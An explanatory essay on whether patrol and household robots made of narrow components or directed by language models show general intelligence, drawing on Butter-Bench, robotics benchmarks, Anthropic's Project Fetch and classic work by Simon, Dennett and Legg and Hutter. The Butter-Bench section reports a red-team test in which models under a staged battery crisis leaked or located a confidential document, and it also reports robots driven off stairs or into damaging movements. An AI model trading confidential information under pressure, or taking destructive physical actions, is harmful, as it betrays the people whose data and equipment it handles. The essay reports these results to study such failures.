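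Layers like these are older than language models. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) traces them to robots with a planner at the top, a behavioural controller at the bottom and a sequencer in between, which later took forms such as the behaviour tree. The planner in those robots chose from a fixed list of actions, whereas a language model can propose things the robot cannot do, so its plans have to be matched to the robot's real skills. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, scored each skill by multiplying the language model's estimate of how much the skill would help with the instruction by a learned estimate of how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. "Pick up the sponge" therefore scored low in a room without a sponge. Code as Policies, from the same year, had the model write a short Python program that called the robot's perception and control functions, as *How Long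 Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes.

Companies now build humanoid robots this way. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) names Google DeepMind, with Gemini Robotics 1.5, and the robot maker Figure, with Helix. Helix uses a language model of 7 billion parameters, which is fast because it is small by current standards. The paper argues that the executor still limits demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher, so a more capable orchestrator would not yet help much.

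In 2026 several research groups used the largest general-purpose models in place of a vision-language-action model. The models output where each gripper should go, and conventional geometry converted that into joint angles. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which analyses such robots on 12 benchmarks, finds that the models reliably identify the right objects and often recover from a failed attempt, but are weak at grasping and alignment.

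### One component is no longer narrow

If a language model directed the robot, the manager could explain the new rule about sheltering by the entrance in one sentence, as they would to a human guard. The model was never trained to guard a car park, but it was trained on a great deal of text about buses, doors and burglars. It might still apply the rule badly, but nobody would have to rebuild it before it could try. On Goertzel's practical test, that counts against calling it narrow.

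Using a language model also changes what a success would show. No part of a conventional patrol robot has any information about pipes, so if the robot dealt sensibly with a burst pipe, the explanation would have to lie in how its parts combine. If a robot directed by a language model did the same, the simplest explanation would be that the model had learned about burst pipes before it was put in the robot. The machine would be a general-purpose component with narrow tools attached, much as an Atlanta robot dog combines a person with a narrow robot. This makes it a poor test of whether narrow parts can add up to general intelligence.

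Goertzel might disagree, since he regarded the language models of 2023 as very wide rather than general. On that view, every part of the newer robot is still narrow AI, even the language model. In either case, explaining what the robot can do requires finding out how much of its ability comes from the language model.

### Butter-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs such as running vending machines, designed Butter-Bench to measure the orchestrator alone. Sharrock and colleagues used a TurtleBot 4, a robot so simple that it needed no vision-language-action model. It is a small wheeled machine with a camera, a laser scanner and software for mapping, avoiding obstacles and docking. It had a tray but no arms.

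The language model controlled the robot through a short list of tools. It could drive a given distance, rotate, wait, dock, undock and check the battery. It could also take photos, view a map with a grid over it, navigate to coordinates, and exchange messages with people on Slack, an office chat service. The model received the result of each action before it chose the next one.

The robot's job was to pass the butter, an idea taken from a cartoon in which a robot has no other purpose. Six language models each attempted six tasks, five times per task. Three people also steered the robot through a web page, using the same tools and without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

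| Task | What the robot had to do | Successful runs, all models | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drive from the dock to the exit and find some packages | 19 of 30 | 100% |
| Infer | Identify the package likely to contain butter, a paper bag marked to be kept cold | 13 of 30 | 100% |
| Absence | Take butter to a user who had left the place marked on the map, and notice | 0 of 30 | 100% |
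| Wait | Deliver the butter and stay until the user confirmed taking it | 3 of 30 | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of no more than four metres | 6 of 30 | 100% |
| Whole job | Collect, deliver and return to the dock within 15 minutes | 8 of 30 | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, completing 40 per cent of its runs, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 (37 per cent), GPT-5 (30 per cent), Gemini ER 1.5 (27 per cent), Grok 4 (23 per cent) and Llama 4 Maverick (7 per cent). The humans averaged 95 per cent.

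No model detected that the user had gone. This may be the most worrying result for a patrol robot, because a large part of its work is detecting that somebody is missing or somewhere unexpected. A much simpler machine could probably have passed with a person detector and one hand-written rule, "if nobody is there on arrival, ask where they are", provided an engineer had anticipated the problem. So a general-purpose orchestrator can fail where a narrow component would succeed, even on a problem that seems trivial to a person.

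The models did almost as badly at waiting. In one run, Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, then sent the robot to its dock six seconds later. The humans had some trouble too, so the messaging itself may have been awkward. The results table puts their success at 67 per cent, while the paper's discussion of its limitations gives 50 per cent for tasks that depended on confirmation.

When planning routes, models repeatedly picked points on a straight line to the kitchen, even though walls were in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because its failed moves gradually nudged the robot round the corner. In the package task, the same model identified the right bag as the likely one, turned the robot for a better view, lost track of its orientation and never gave an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told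 to "pass the butter", once replied with the cartoon robot's lines instead of doing the task.

Gemini ER 1.5 is a version of Gemini tuned for embodied reasoning, or reasoning about space, objects and movement for robots. It scored lower than the untuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this is limited evidence that the tuning did not help. Google does not specify which Gemini model it tuned, and the response times resemble those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the comparison may be between a small tuned model and a large untuned one. Gemini ER 1.5 also failed the whole job three times because it asked too many questions. Had those runs succeeded, it would have completed 11 of its 30 runs, against 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

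Some trials went wrong in ways the scores do not show. One model tried to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Later, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them for a warning, and drove it off the edge. The researchers also made models believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered a repair in return for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, possibly without recognising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 withheld the picture but gave the laptop's exact location.

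The idea for that test came from a fault during early development, when the dock stopped working while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was directing the robot. The model produced pages of mock error reports, including "SYSTEM HAS ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS", followed by a musical about docking. A behaviour tree would have tried the dock again. The researchers could not reproduce the episode with newer models.

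### Changing the director and keeping the robot

Butter-Bench kept the robot's body, tools and tasks the same while changing who or what directed it, and success ranged from 7 to 95 per cent. A person directing the robot completed 95 per cent of the tasks, so a language model's score of 40 per cent was limited mostly by the model rather than by the robot's wheels and camera.

The samples are small but large enough to support this conclusion. With 30 runs per model, first and second place differ by a single success, so the order of the top few models means little. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12 successes and Llama 4 Maverick's two, and even less likely to explain the gap between any model and the humans. The zeros are less conclusive for individual models, since a model that notices an absent user 40 per cent of the time would still fail all five runs in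 about 8 per cent of tests. The 30 failures across six models are stronger evidence, since a success rate of 10 per cent would produce them only about 4 per cent of the time.

A more serious concern is that the people worked through a web page and the models through text and images. If this difference was unfair to either side, it was probably unfair to the people, because Andon Labs designed the tools for language models and the models were faster than the humans on the runs they completed.

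A harness can also hold a model back, which makes it hard to separate the model's ability from the harness's effect. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, removed parts of a harness one at a time while GPT-6 Astra directed a simulated robot. Without a record of its earlier decisions, the model completed two of four box-filling trials instead of all four, and it kept repeating the same actions in the two it failed. Without a description of the gripper, it completed seven of ten picking tasks instead of nine. These tests are very small, but they suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 40 per cent depended on its harness and might have been higher with a better one.

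The choice of robot is the main limit on the conclusion. Andon Labs picked a machine that could physically do everything the tasks required, so its hardware was unlikely to limit performance. The result may not apply to a robot with arms.

Newer models have since overtaken all six. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models in a larger substitution experiment, described in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. Each model controlled the same two-armed robot in tasks that included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each had 20 trials per task and up to 40 actions per trial. For every action, the model set the position, angle and opening of each gripper, then received new camera images. The researchers gave credit for partial progress.

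The best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, each averaged about 48 per cent. On some tasks, the choice of model made a large difference. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70 per cent of trials, and the four weaker ones in at most 25 per cent. All nine recognised that the bowls were too wide for the gripper, so it would have to pinch the rim. But the rim was so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. The stronger models consistently lifted the bowl to check, while the weaker ones often misread the sensor and wasted actions trying to pick up a bowl they already held.

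On another task, the choice of language model made little difference. The robot had to stand two bottles upright, but they lay so far away that its arms were almost fully stretched, and the software restricted how far the grippers could tilt. In 180 trials, the models stood one bottle upright in six and never both. There was no human baseline, so it is unclear whether a person could have done better with the same arms.

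GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials from video, including its own, which is a good reason to ignore small differences between models. The difference between 70 and 25 per cent on the bowls is too large to ignore for that reason.

In a simulated set of tasks called RoboColiseum, Huang and colleagues gave a different robot and harness to four of the five language models that did well with the real bowls: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All four had success rates of at least 70 per cent with the real bowls, but they scored zero at stacking bowls in the simulation because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. The bowls, step limits and scoring also differed, so nobody can say which change caused the drop. But a language model that can stack bowls with one robot may be unable to do so with another, and the substitution argument holds only for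 the robot on which somebody has tested it.

### Understanding the task and doing it

In the same simulation, the four language models were much better at understanding instructions than at handling objects. They scored between 86 and 99 per cent on picking the right object from a description, but between 39 and 47 per cent on general manipulation, which included pouring, scooping and opening doors. Specialised robot policies, which engineers train to produce movements, scored between 63 and 66 per cent on manipulation but mostly scored lower than the language models on instructions. These results support the design of Helix and Gemini Robotics, in which a language model interprets the task and a trained executor carries it out.

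Other evidence is more mixed. Leet and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra outperformed all 40 published policies on a different set of simulated tasks, RoboDojo. The researchers also tried Astra on real robot arms, but stopped after 33 trials because it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged the hardware.

Leet and colleagues calculate that the best score on their tasks doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a plausible range of 36 to 60 days. This estimate is based on a short period and a small set of models. The best score is 48 per cent, so it can double only about once more before reaching the maximum of 100 per cent.

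Speed is still a problem for robots that have to react quickly. The fastest configuration, GPT-6 Astra on a premium service, took 1.1 minutes for each completed step of a task, at $4.51 a step. Gemini 4 Argon took so long to decide that the robot sometimes overheated an arm while holding it in an awkward position. In the simulation, Astra needed an average of 32 minutes for ten simple tasks, nearly all of which involved picking up one object. A patrol robot with ordinary navigation software needs far fewer decisions, since "drive to the fire door" is a single call to that software. But a man can walk out of a car park in one minute, and conventional components would still have to handle quick reactions such as stopping for a child.

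### Changed cameras, lighting and wording

A security robot also has to work on a wet night with dirt on its lens. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of such changes by varying one thing at a time in the picking tasks: the lighting and background, the camera position, the image quality, the wording of the instruction or the robot's starting pose. They kept the objects and the goal the same.

Every change lowered every model's score. Rewording instructions without changing their meaning lowered scores by 9 to 18 percentage points, which is surprising for systems whose main strength is language. Moving the camera lowered them by 10 to 20 points. Reducing image quality varied most in its effect. With lost frames, a partly covered lens or visual noise, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 97 to 76 per cent, while GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 96 to 18 per cent.

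The benchmark's public leaderboard allows a rough comparison with specialised policies, which include vision-language-action models. Averaged over the five kinds of change, the four leading policies lost between 3 and 14 points and the language models lost between 13 and 25, so general knowledge did not make the language models more robust than the policies. However, the policies started from lower scores, and their makers may have trained them on varied images to prepare them for such changes. If so, the policies were robust because engineers had anticipated the changes, and they might not handle other changes as well.

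Given each robot's geometry, Astra put away chess pieces on four different robot models through the same interface. A conventional controller would normally need more extensive rework to move between robots. This is some evidence that Astra can adapt to different bodies, although the demonstration did not include a success rate.

### Language models that write the robot's software

A language model can also do the engineers' work by writing the programs that control a robot, instead of choosing each action while the robot runs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this in *Project Fetch* (2025) with eight employees who had little experience with robots. Two teams of four each had a robot dog and one day to make it fetch a beach ball, first with a handheld controller, then with their own software, and finally without human steering. One team could use Claude, while the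 other could use only the internet.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The other team believed some wrong information online, discarded the easiest connection method and eventually got a hint from the organisers. Neither team got its robot dog to retrieve the ball by itself, though the Claude team's dog could find the ball and push it around.

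That team also built a narrow component, a detector trained to recognise green balls because the team's own ball was green. The detector worked until somebody put the ball on the green artificial grass that served as home base. Earlier, the team had told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser caught the dog before it hit the table.

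Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment was small, with two teams on one day. The participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the second team more than it would have slowed people who had never relied on it.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks for the second phase of *Project Fetch*, with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The model still could not write a program that brought the ball back. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards home, but with too little control. People using a handheld controller had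 managed gentle nudges after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a working program, so the dog was capable of the task.

The tasks did not include low-level control such as walking, which the dog's own software already handled. Even so, the result complicates Goertzel's practical test. If an onboard language model can do the reprogramming in ten minutes, the detector it writes is just as narrow, but the robot as a whole needs much less help from people. The robot might then fix the green-ball problem by itself, provided the model detects it.

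In *Project Pilot*, the test closest to security work, Anthropic and Andon Labs had language models write software for a drone to find a particular person in an office from a reference photo and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five parts: building a 3D model of the office from video, locating the drone in it, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. It tested 15 models in simulation and compared their programs with ones its staff had written with the help of coding agents.

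Claude Fable 5, the best of them, beat the staff's programs on four parts in at least one run, but reached only about 47 per cent of their standard on the first part, the 3D model. On a real drone, its software detected and followed a person better than the staff's did. But the drone could not get from one room to another, because errors in the 3D model spread to the parts that relied on it. The drone flew into a wall that the software had classed as a doorway.

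Averaged over ten runs, Fable 5 matched the staff on three parts instead of four. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that models can do something consistently about six months after they can do it once. The drone also flew slowly and indoors, on one floor plan with few people around, so an outdoor patrol would be harder.

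## Why combinations of simple parts look intelligent

A language model gives a robot wide knowledge, which helps explain why the robot seems to understand its job. It is harder to explain why a conventional patrol robot, which runs on a five-branch behaviour tree and a few timers, seems to deal with a stranger much as a guard would. This impression comes partly from the car park where the robot works, but much more from how the people watching interpret its behaviour.

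### The ant on the beach

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Simon imagines drawing its path and showing the unlabelled sketch to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier, a boat sailing upwind or even a student's search for a proof. But the ant needs only a rough sense of where home is and a few ways of getting past obstacles. Simon argues that most of the path's complexity comes from the beach.

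He meant this as a hypothesis that somebody could test by giving an artificial ant a few such rules and comparing its path with a real ant's. He also mentioned a precursor of the patrol robot, Grey Walter's electromechanical "turtle", which explored a surface and periodically returned to its nest to recharge.

In an empty car park, a patrol robot would drive in straight lines between waypoints. With pillars, badly parked cars and a few people in the way, the same programs make it swerve and hesitate, as if it were thinking about where to go. The Houston robot seemed so patient largely because the human boss kept stepping in front of it.

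Simon's argument does not show that simple mechanisms cannot be intelligent, because he applied it to people too. He thought human behaviour was complex largely because people's surroundings are, and he was inclined to count the contents of memory as part of those surroundings. On his account, a person differs from the ant because a person can learn better methods and store them. A guard can remember a wrong turn the next day, whereas the patrol robot's rules stay the same until an engineer changes them.

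### Simple reactions that look like purposes

In 1984, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published designs for a series of imaginary vehicles that seem to have personalities. One is a small cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor on each of two rear wheels. Each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left wheel speeds up and the cart turns right, away from the lamp.

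Crossing the wires makes the same lamp speed up the right wheel, so the cart swings left, towards the lamp, and accelerates until it hits it. In passages reproduced by the University of Sussex, Braitenberg calls the first cart a coward and the second aggressive, because the second hits light sources "as if it wanted to destroy them". If the wires are uncrossed and light slows the wheels instead, the cart turns towards the lamp and comes gently to rest near it, which Braitenberg calls love.

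Inferring the cart's wiring from its behaviour is much harder than building the cart and watching what it does, because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007) quotes Braitenberg's conclusion that people tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity. It required students to test this by showing three volunteers three simulated robots with the same light-seeking program, and noting whether the volunteers used words such as "likes" and "wants". Two of the robots had lamps on their backs, so they could attract one another.

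A patrol robot can follow a man with its camera using a rule hardly more complicated than Braitenberg's. The detector draws a box around him, and the robot turns at a speed proportional to the distance between the box and the centre of the image. To the man, the robot seems interested in him.

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes mobile robots he built that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices without a central plan. Their control system consisted of activities running in parallel, each with its own connection to the world through sensing and action. One activity in such a robot might steer it away from anything close while another steers it toward open space. To a visitor, the robot would seem to be exploring the office and politely avoiding the staff, although no component contained a plan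 to do either.

According to *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history that borrows Brooks's title, Brooks said he had rejected explicit goals inside the machine but allowed partial models of its surroundings. He was replying to critics who thought he had ruled out all internal models of the world. The conventional patrol robot is further from his ideal because it has a full map and a planner, but none of its branches represents the goal of protecting the car park. An onlooker infers that goal from the combined behaviour of five branches that each do something else.

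Brooks regarded his robots' intelligence as real. He called them intelligent "Creatures" and expected to build on their abilities. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that control without reasoning has limits and that going beyond them requires concepts. Patrol robots seem to fit Kirsh's view. Moving safely among people takes little or no reasoning, but working out why a man is trying several car doors probably requires it.

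### Observers who supply the mind

Even cardboard shapes can seem to have minds. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They made the film by moving cut-outs slightly between exposures.

Thirty-four women were asked only to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 saw the shapes as living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fought over a woman, who hid in a room until the second man helped her escape.

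In another experiment, 35 of 36 students described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". This is weaker evidence that people see minds spontaneously, because Heider and Simmel had told the students to interpret the shapes as people. A third group saw the film backwards, and 42 of its 44 members still described human actions, though their stories varied more. The questions for this group also asked what kind of "person" each shape was. The first experiment had no such prompt, so it is the best evidence of the three.

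A security robot gives observers far more reasons to see intent than a triangle does, because it has a front, approaches people, and may have a badge. When it lingers after someone leaves, a viewer can easily believe it is making sure they don't come back, although it is only running a timer.

Speech makes the impression of intelligence stronger. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, looked for patterns in what people typed and turned their own words into replies, often like a psychotherapist's. Some users confided in it as if it understood them. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because of its words is now called the *ELIZA effect*.

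Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Understands by Not Understanding* (2021) describes advice from the computer scientist Siklossy to people writing an ELIZA program. If the program found nothing it could use in a sentence, it should answer, "I understand." On a patrol robot, this trick could do harm, because a man who says he has chest pains and hears "I understand" from the loudspeaker may stop looking for help.

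The ELIZA effect explains less of a robot's apparent intelligence when its speech comes from a current language model, because the model's reply depends on the content of what the man said. The effect doesn't explain why an Atlanta robot dog seems intelligent in conversation, because a person is speaking through it.

### What a person could also do

People constantly judge what others can do from a small sample. Brooks (2017) points out that if a stranger gives a visitor sensible directions in the visitor's language, the visitor will probably trust the stranger to explain how to pay on the bus. If a hardware shop assistant sends a customer to the garden tools for electrical fittings, the customer will ask somebody else about bathroom fixtures. Brooks calls this moving from *performance*, how well somebody did one thing, to *competence*, what they can do more generally. It works well for judging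 people because human abilities tend to come in familiar groups.

His example of where it fails for machines is a program that labels a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who could say that would also know the shape of a Frisbee, roughly how far people throw one, and that a three-month-old baby cannot play. The labelling programs of 2017 could not answer questions about any of these things.

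The example is dated, because language models that accept images now answer such questions easily, but the inference is still unreliable. A person who can stack bowls in one kitchen can generally do it in another, but four of the language models that stacked bowls well with one robot could not do it at all with another.

People usually overestimate a patrol robot because of something it does very well. Its detector, trained to find people, may pick out a man at the far end of a dark car park whom a human guard might have missed. However well it finds people, the detector has no label for an injury. An observer will still naturally assume that the robot could tell whether the man is hurt, because a person who saw him that clearly would also see any blood on his shirt.

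### Names that promise too much

Engineers can mislead themselves in the same way by giving their programs ambitious names. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programs with parts called UNDERSTAND or GOAL, names he called "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) revived the complaint. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to prove. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something (*wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

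*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, describes a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If a programmer renames the second label G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073.

The car-park robot's behaviour tree has branches called INVESTIGATE and CALL FOR HELP. With McDermott's kind of names, it looks like this:

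```
G0031   value A below 20?                 -> go to point 0 -> wait until A = 100
G0032   box flagged and still listed?     -> send image to address 1 -> wait
G0033   box nearer than 6?                -> speed 0 -> play file 3 -> wait 20
G0034   box listed?                       -> go to 6 from box
G0035   go to next point
```

G0034 no longer looks much like an investigation, because it only brings the robot closer. G0033's old name, WARN, fits better, because file 3 does warn people, as a painted sign would. The test therefore allows some human words for machines. It separates names that describe what a component does from names that describe what its programmer hoped it would do. "Decide" needs the same check, as does "orchestrator", which suggests a conductor who knows the whole piece.

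Brooks uses Marvin Minsky's term *suitcase words* for words such as "learn" and "see", which each cover many different abilities. A research paper may show that a program does one small part of what "recognise" means in a person. The press office may then announce that the machine recognises people, and a buyer may expect it to identify the night cleaner by her walk.

### How demonstrations select situations

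A demonstration can strengthen these impressions even when nothing is faked. Suppose a patrol depends on five components, and each copes with 95 per cent of the situations at a site. If their failures are independent, all five cope with about 77 per cent of situations (0.95⁵). A salesman who knows which situations those are can keep to them and give repeated demonstrations without a failure.

In practice, failures cluster. Rain at night can disrupt the camera, the detector and the tracker together, so the true figure may be higher than 77 per cent. But the failures will then be concentrated in weather when nobody schedules a demonstration. Demonstrations usually take place on a mapped floor in good light, with an employee playing the intruder by walking upright. DARPA's detector would probably have done well under those conditions, but it began to fail when the Marines somersaulted.

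Ordinary patrols also hide failures. If the detector misses a man, the robot drives past him, and anyone watching from a distance sees an uneventful patrol. If the detector finds him, the robot stops, speaks and sends a picture. People therefore remember when the components worked together and don't notice many of the failures.

### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the best defence of onlookers who treat a robot as though it had goals. In his view, this is not a mistake if it lets them predict what the robot will do.

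Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a machine will do. From the *physical stance*, one predicts from its physical state and the laws of nature, for example, that a robot with a flat battery will not move. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it works as designed, so a robot with a 20-second timer will wait 20 seconds. From the *intentional stance*, one asks what information and goals it has and predicts that it will do the sensible thing. Dennett's example was a chess computer too complex for even its designers to predict in the first two ways, so an opponent had to assume that it would choose a good move.

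At that point Dennett claimed only that the method was useful. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour the method predicts reliably and in great quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". To use the method, one attributes to the system the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position. It ought to believe everything relevant to its desires that its experience has made available.

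For the car-park robot, the obvious desires are to keep intruders out and people safe. They make a fair number of correct predictions, but only up to a point:

| Situation | Prediction from those goals | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A van blocks the direct route | It goes round | The planner finds another route |
| The man ignores the warning | It gets help | It sends his picture to the guard |
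| He says into the intercom that he has dropped his keys | It gives him time to look | The 20-second timer keeps running |
| He keeps stepping behind a van | It remembers that it has warned him | The tracker may give him a new number, and the warning starts again |
| He is lying injured | It tries to get him medical help | It tells him that the car park is closed |
| The guard does not answer and the battery runs low | It tries to reach someone else before leaving | It drives to its dock |

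The fourth case could even defeat the robot. If the man stays behind the van long enough to get a new number each time before the timer runs out, the robot could keep warning him all night without ever calling the guard. Simon remarks that it is easy to trap an ant in deep detours, and somebody could similarly trap this robot in a loop of warnings.

Dennett foresaw failures of this kind. He says that intentional predictions are vulnerable to "design weaknesses and lapses", and that one should start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards. A defender could attribute more modest goals to the robot. "It is trying to reach the next waypoint" remains accurate when a van blocks the way and the robot takes another route. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett on patterns in human affairs that survive such disturbances, and the robot's rerouting is a small mechanical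 example. "It is trying to keep people safe" stops fitting the robot's behaviour when a man is lying down.

The defender can keep revising the desires attributed to the robot until the predictions are right. By then, the desires will be to stay six metres from anything labelled "person", to play a recording, and to charge at 20 per cent whatever else is happening. These restate the behaviour tree, and the design stance would have given the same predictions more easily. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* raises a similar worry about Dennett's thermostat. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by different things it senses, and no single mechanism explains them all, so "it wants food" connects behaviour that would otherwise seem unrelated. The patrol robot gets help in only one way, through one branch of the tree, so saying that it wants help adds little for anyone who has seen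 that branch.

For a passer-by who doesn't know how the robot works, the intentional stance is a sensible way to predict that it will stop and that a guard may come. Heider and Simmel similarly described their own film with words such as "fight" and "chase" because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. The stance can mislead when someone expects a robot that responds to a loiterer to respond to a casualty too. Experiments have examined how readily people rely on such robots.

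Even if Dennett is completely right, that does not make the robot generally intelligent, because a machine can have goals in his sense within a very narrow domain. His chess computer qualifies for the intentional stance although it can only play chess, and he describes its rationality as "pinched and artificial".

His argument is stronger for a robot directed by a language model. Nobody can look up such a model's next action in a tree with five branches, so asking what a sensible agent would do may be the only practical way to predict it. Researchers can still check these predictions. A sensible waiter who brought butter to an empty spot would notice that the customer had gone, but none of the models in Butter-Bench did.

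## What general intelligence requires and how to test a robot for it

Whether a robot seems intelligent depends heavily on who is watching, so a buyer needs a better standard. A simple definition of general intelligence is the ability to do well at many different tasks, including new ones. That is a start, but it leaves open how many tasks are enough, how well the robot must do them, and whether it matters that engineers spent two years preparing it. Researchers have proposed more exact definitions, and the same patrol robot scores rather differently under them.

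### Adding up performance across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. Many of these shared the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which Legg and Hutter turned into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. It can be anything that takes in the history of what it has observed, done and earned, and produces a next action.
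- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
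- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

For the patrol robot, one environment might be a night in the car park, with a reward for each incident it handles well. Another might be a card game.

A toy case shows how specialists score under the sum. Suppose there are only three environments, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The machine has to follow a wall in the first, find a person in the second and answer a driver's questions in the third.

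| Machine | Wall (1/2) | Person (1/4) | Questions (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perfect specialists | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| One generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Three perfect specialists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The generalist beats the two specialists because they score zero in the most heavily weighted environment. Adding a third specialist raises the composite's score to the maximum, provided the orchestrator always selects the right specialist. If it selected correctly only 60 per cent of the time, and the composite scored zero otherwise, the composite's score would fall to 0.525, the same as the generalist's.

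The toy case overstates how well specialists score, because a car park is far too complex to have a weight of 1/4. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), so an expert in that environment alone scores almost nothing. Legg and Hutter make this point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It scores lower than a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded, because the crude program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. One of their sample environments rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. A child would probably work that out within a minute, but the conventional patrol robot never would, because nothing in its behaviour tree changes in response to reward.

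Nobody can calculate K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), which tries to build a practical test from the measure, describes the job as "not straightforward". Complexity also depends somewhat on the programming language used to write the descriptions, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. A security firm might object to it too, since the firm cares far more about how a robot performs in car parks than in abstract games.

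More important for composites, the measure does not account for how a machine acquired its breadth. The three specialists score 0.875 whether they taught themselves or a thousand engineers wrote them by hand. Slow learning does lower the score, because an agent scores little while it is still finding out what to do, but there is no penalty for built-in knowledge.

### The machine that looks everything up

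Ned Block's lookup machine is an extreme case of this. Its table holds a reply for every way a conversation could have gone so far, so it responds correctly without working anything out.

A patrol robot could in theory run on such a table, if somebody had written down the best next movement for every possible history of sensor readings. The robot would call an ambulance for the injured man, wait while another man looked for his keys, and move everyone away from a burst pipe. But the table would be too large ever to exist. Even if the robot's sensors could distinguish only 1,000 situations each second, there would be 10^60 possible histories after 20 seconds, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms.

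Legg and Hutter accept the consequence. A machine with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Chollet (2019) disagrees in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that if an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's, and the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. On that view, the table-driven robot's apparent intelligence comes entirely from whoever filled in the table.

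One reply, which Legg and Hutter attribute to David Dowe, is to require the machine to have a compressed representation of the subject as well as give the right answers. This would exclude the lookup table, which compresses nothing. But testers would then have to examine the machine's internals, which a test of outward behaviour was meant to avoid.

The disagreement matters less for machines that people can build. Any table that fits inside a robot has gaps, as does any set of rules and detectors, and a task that the makers did not foresee has a good chance of falling into one. Legg and Hutter distrust IQ tests for computers because a collection of programs that each solve one type of question could earn a respectable score and still be "next to useless" at anything else. Their complaint is about the narrow choice of questions, so testers who agree with them and testers who agree with Chollet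 should both want tasks that nobody prepared for.

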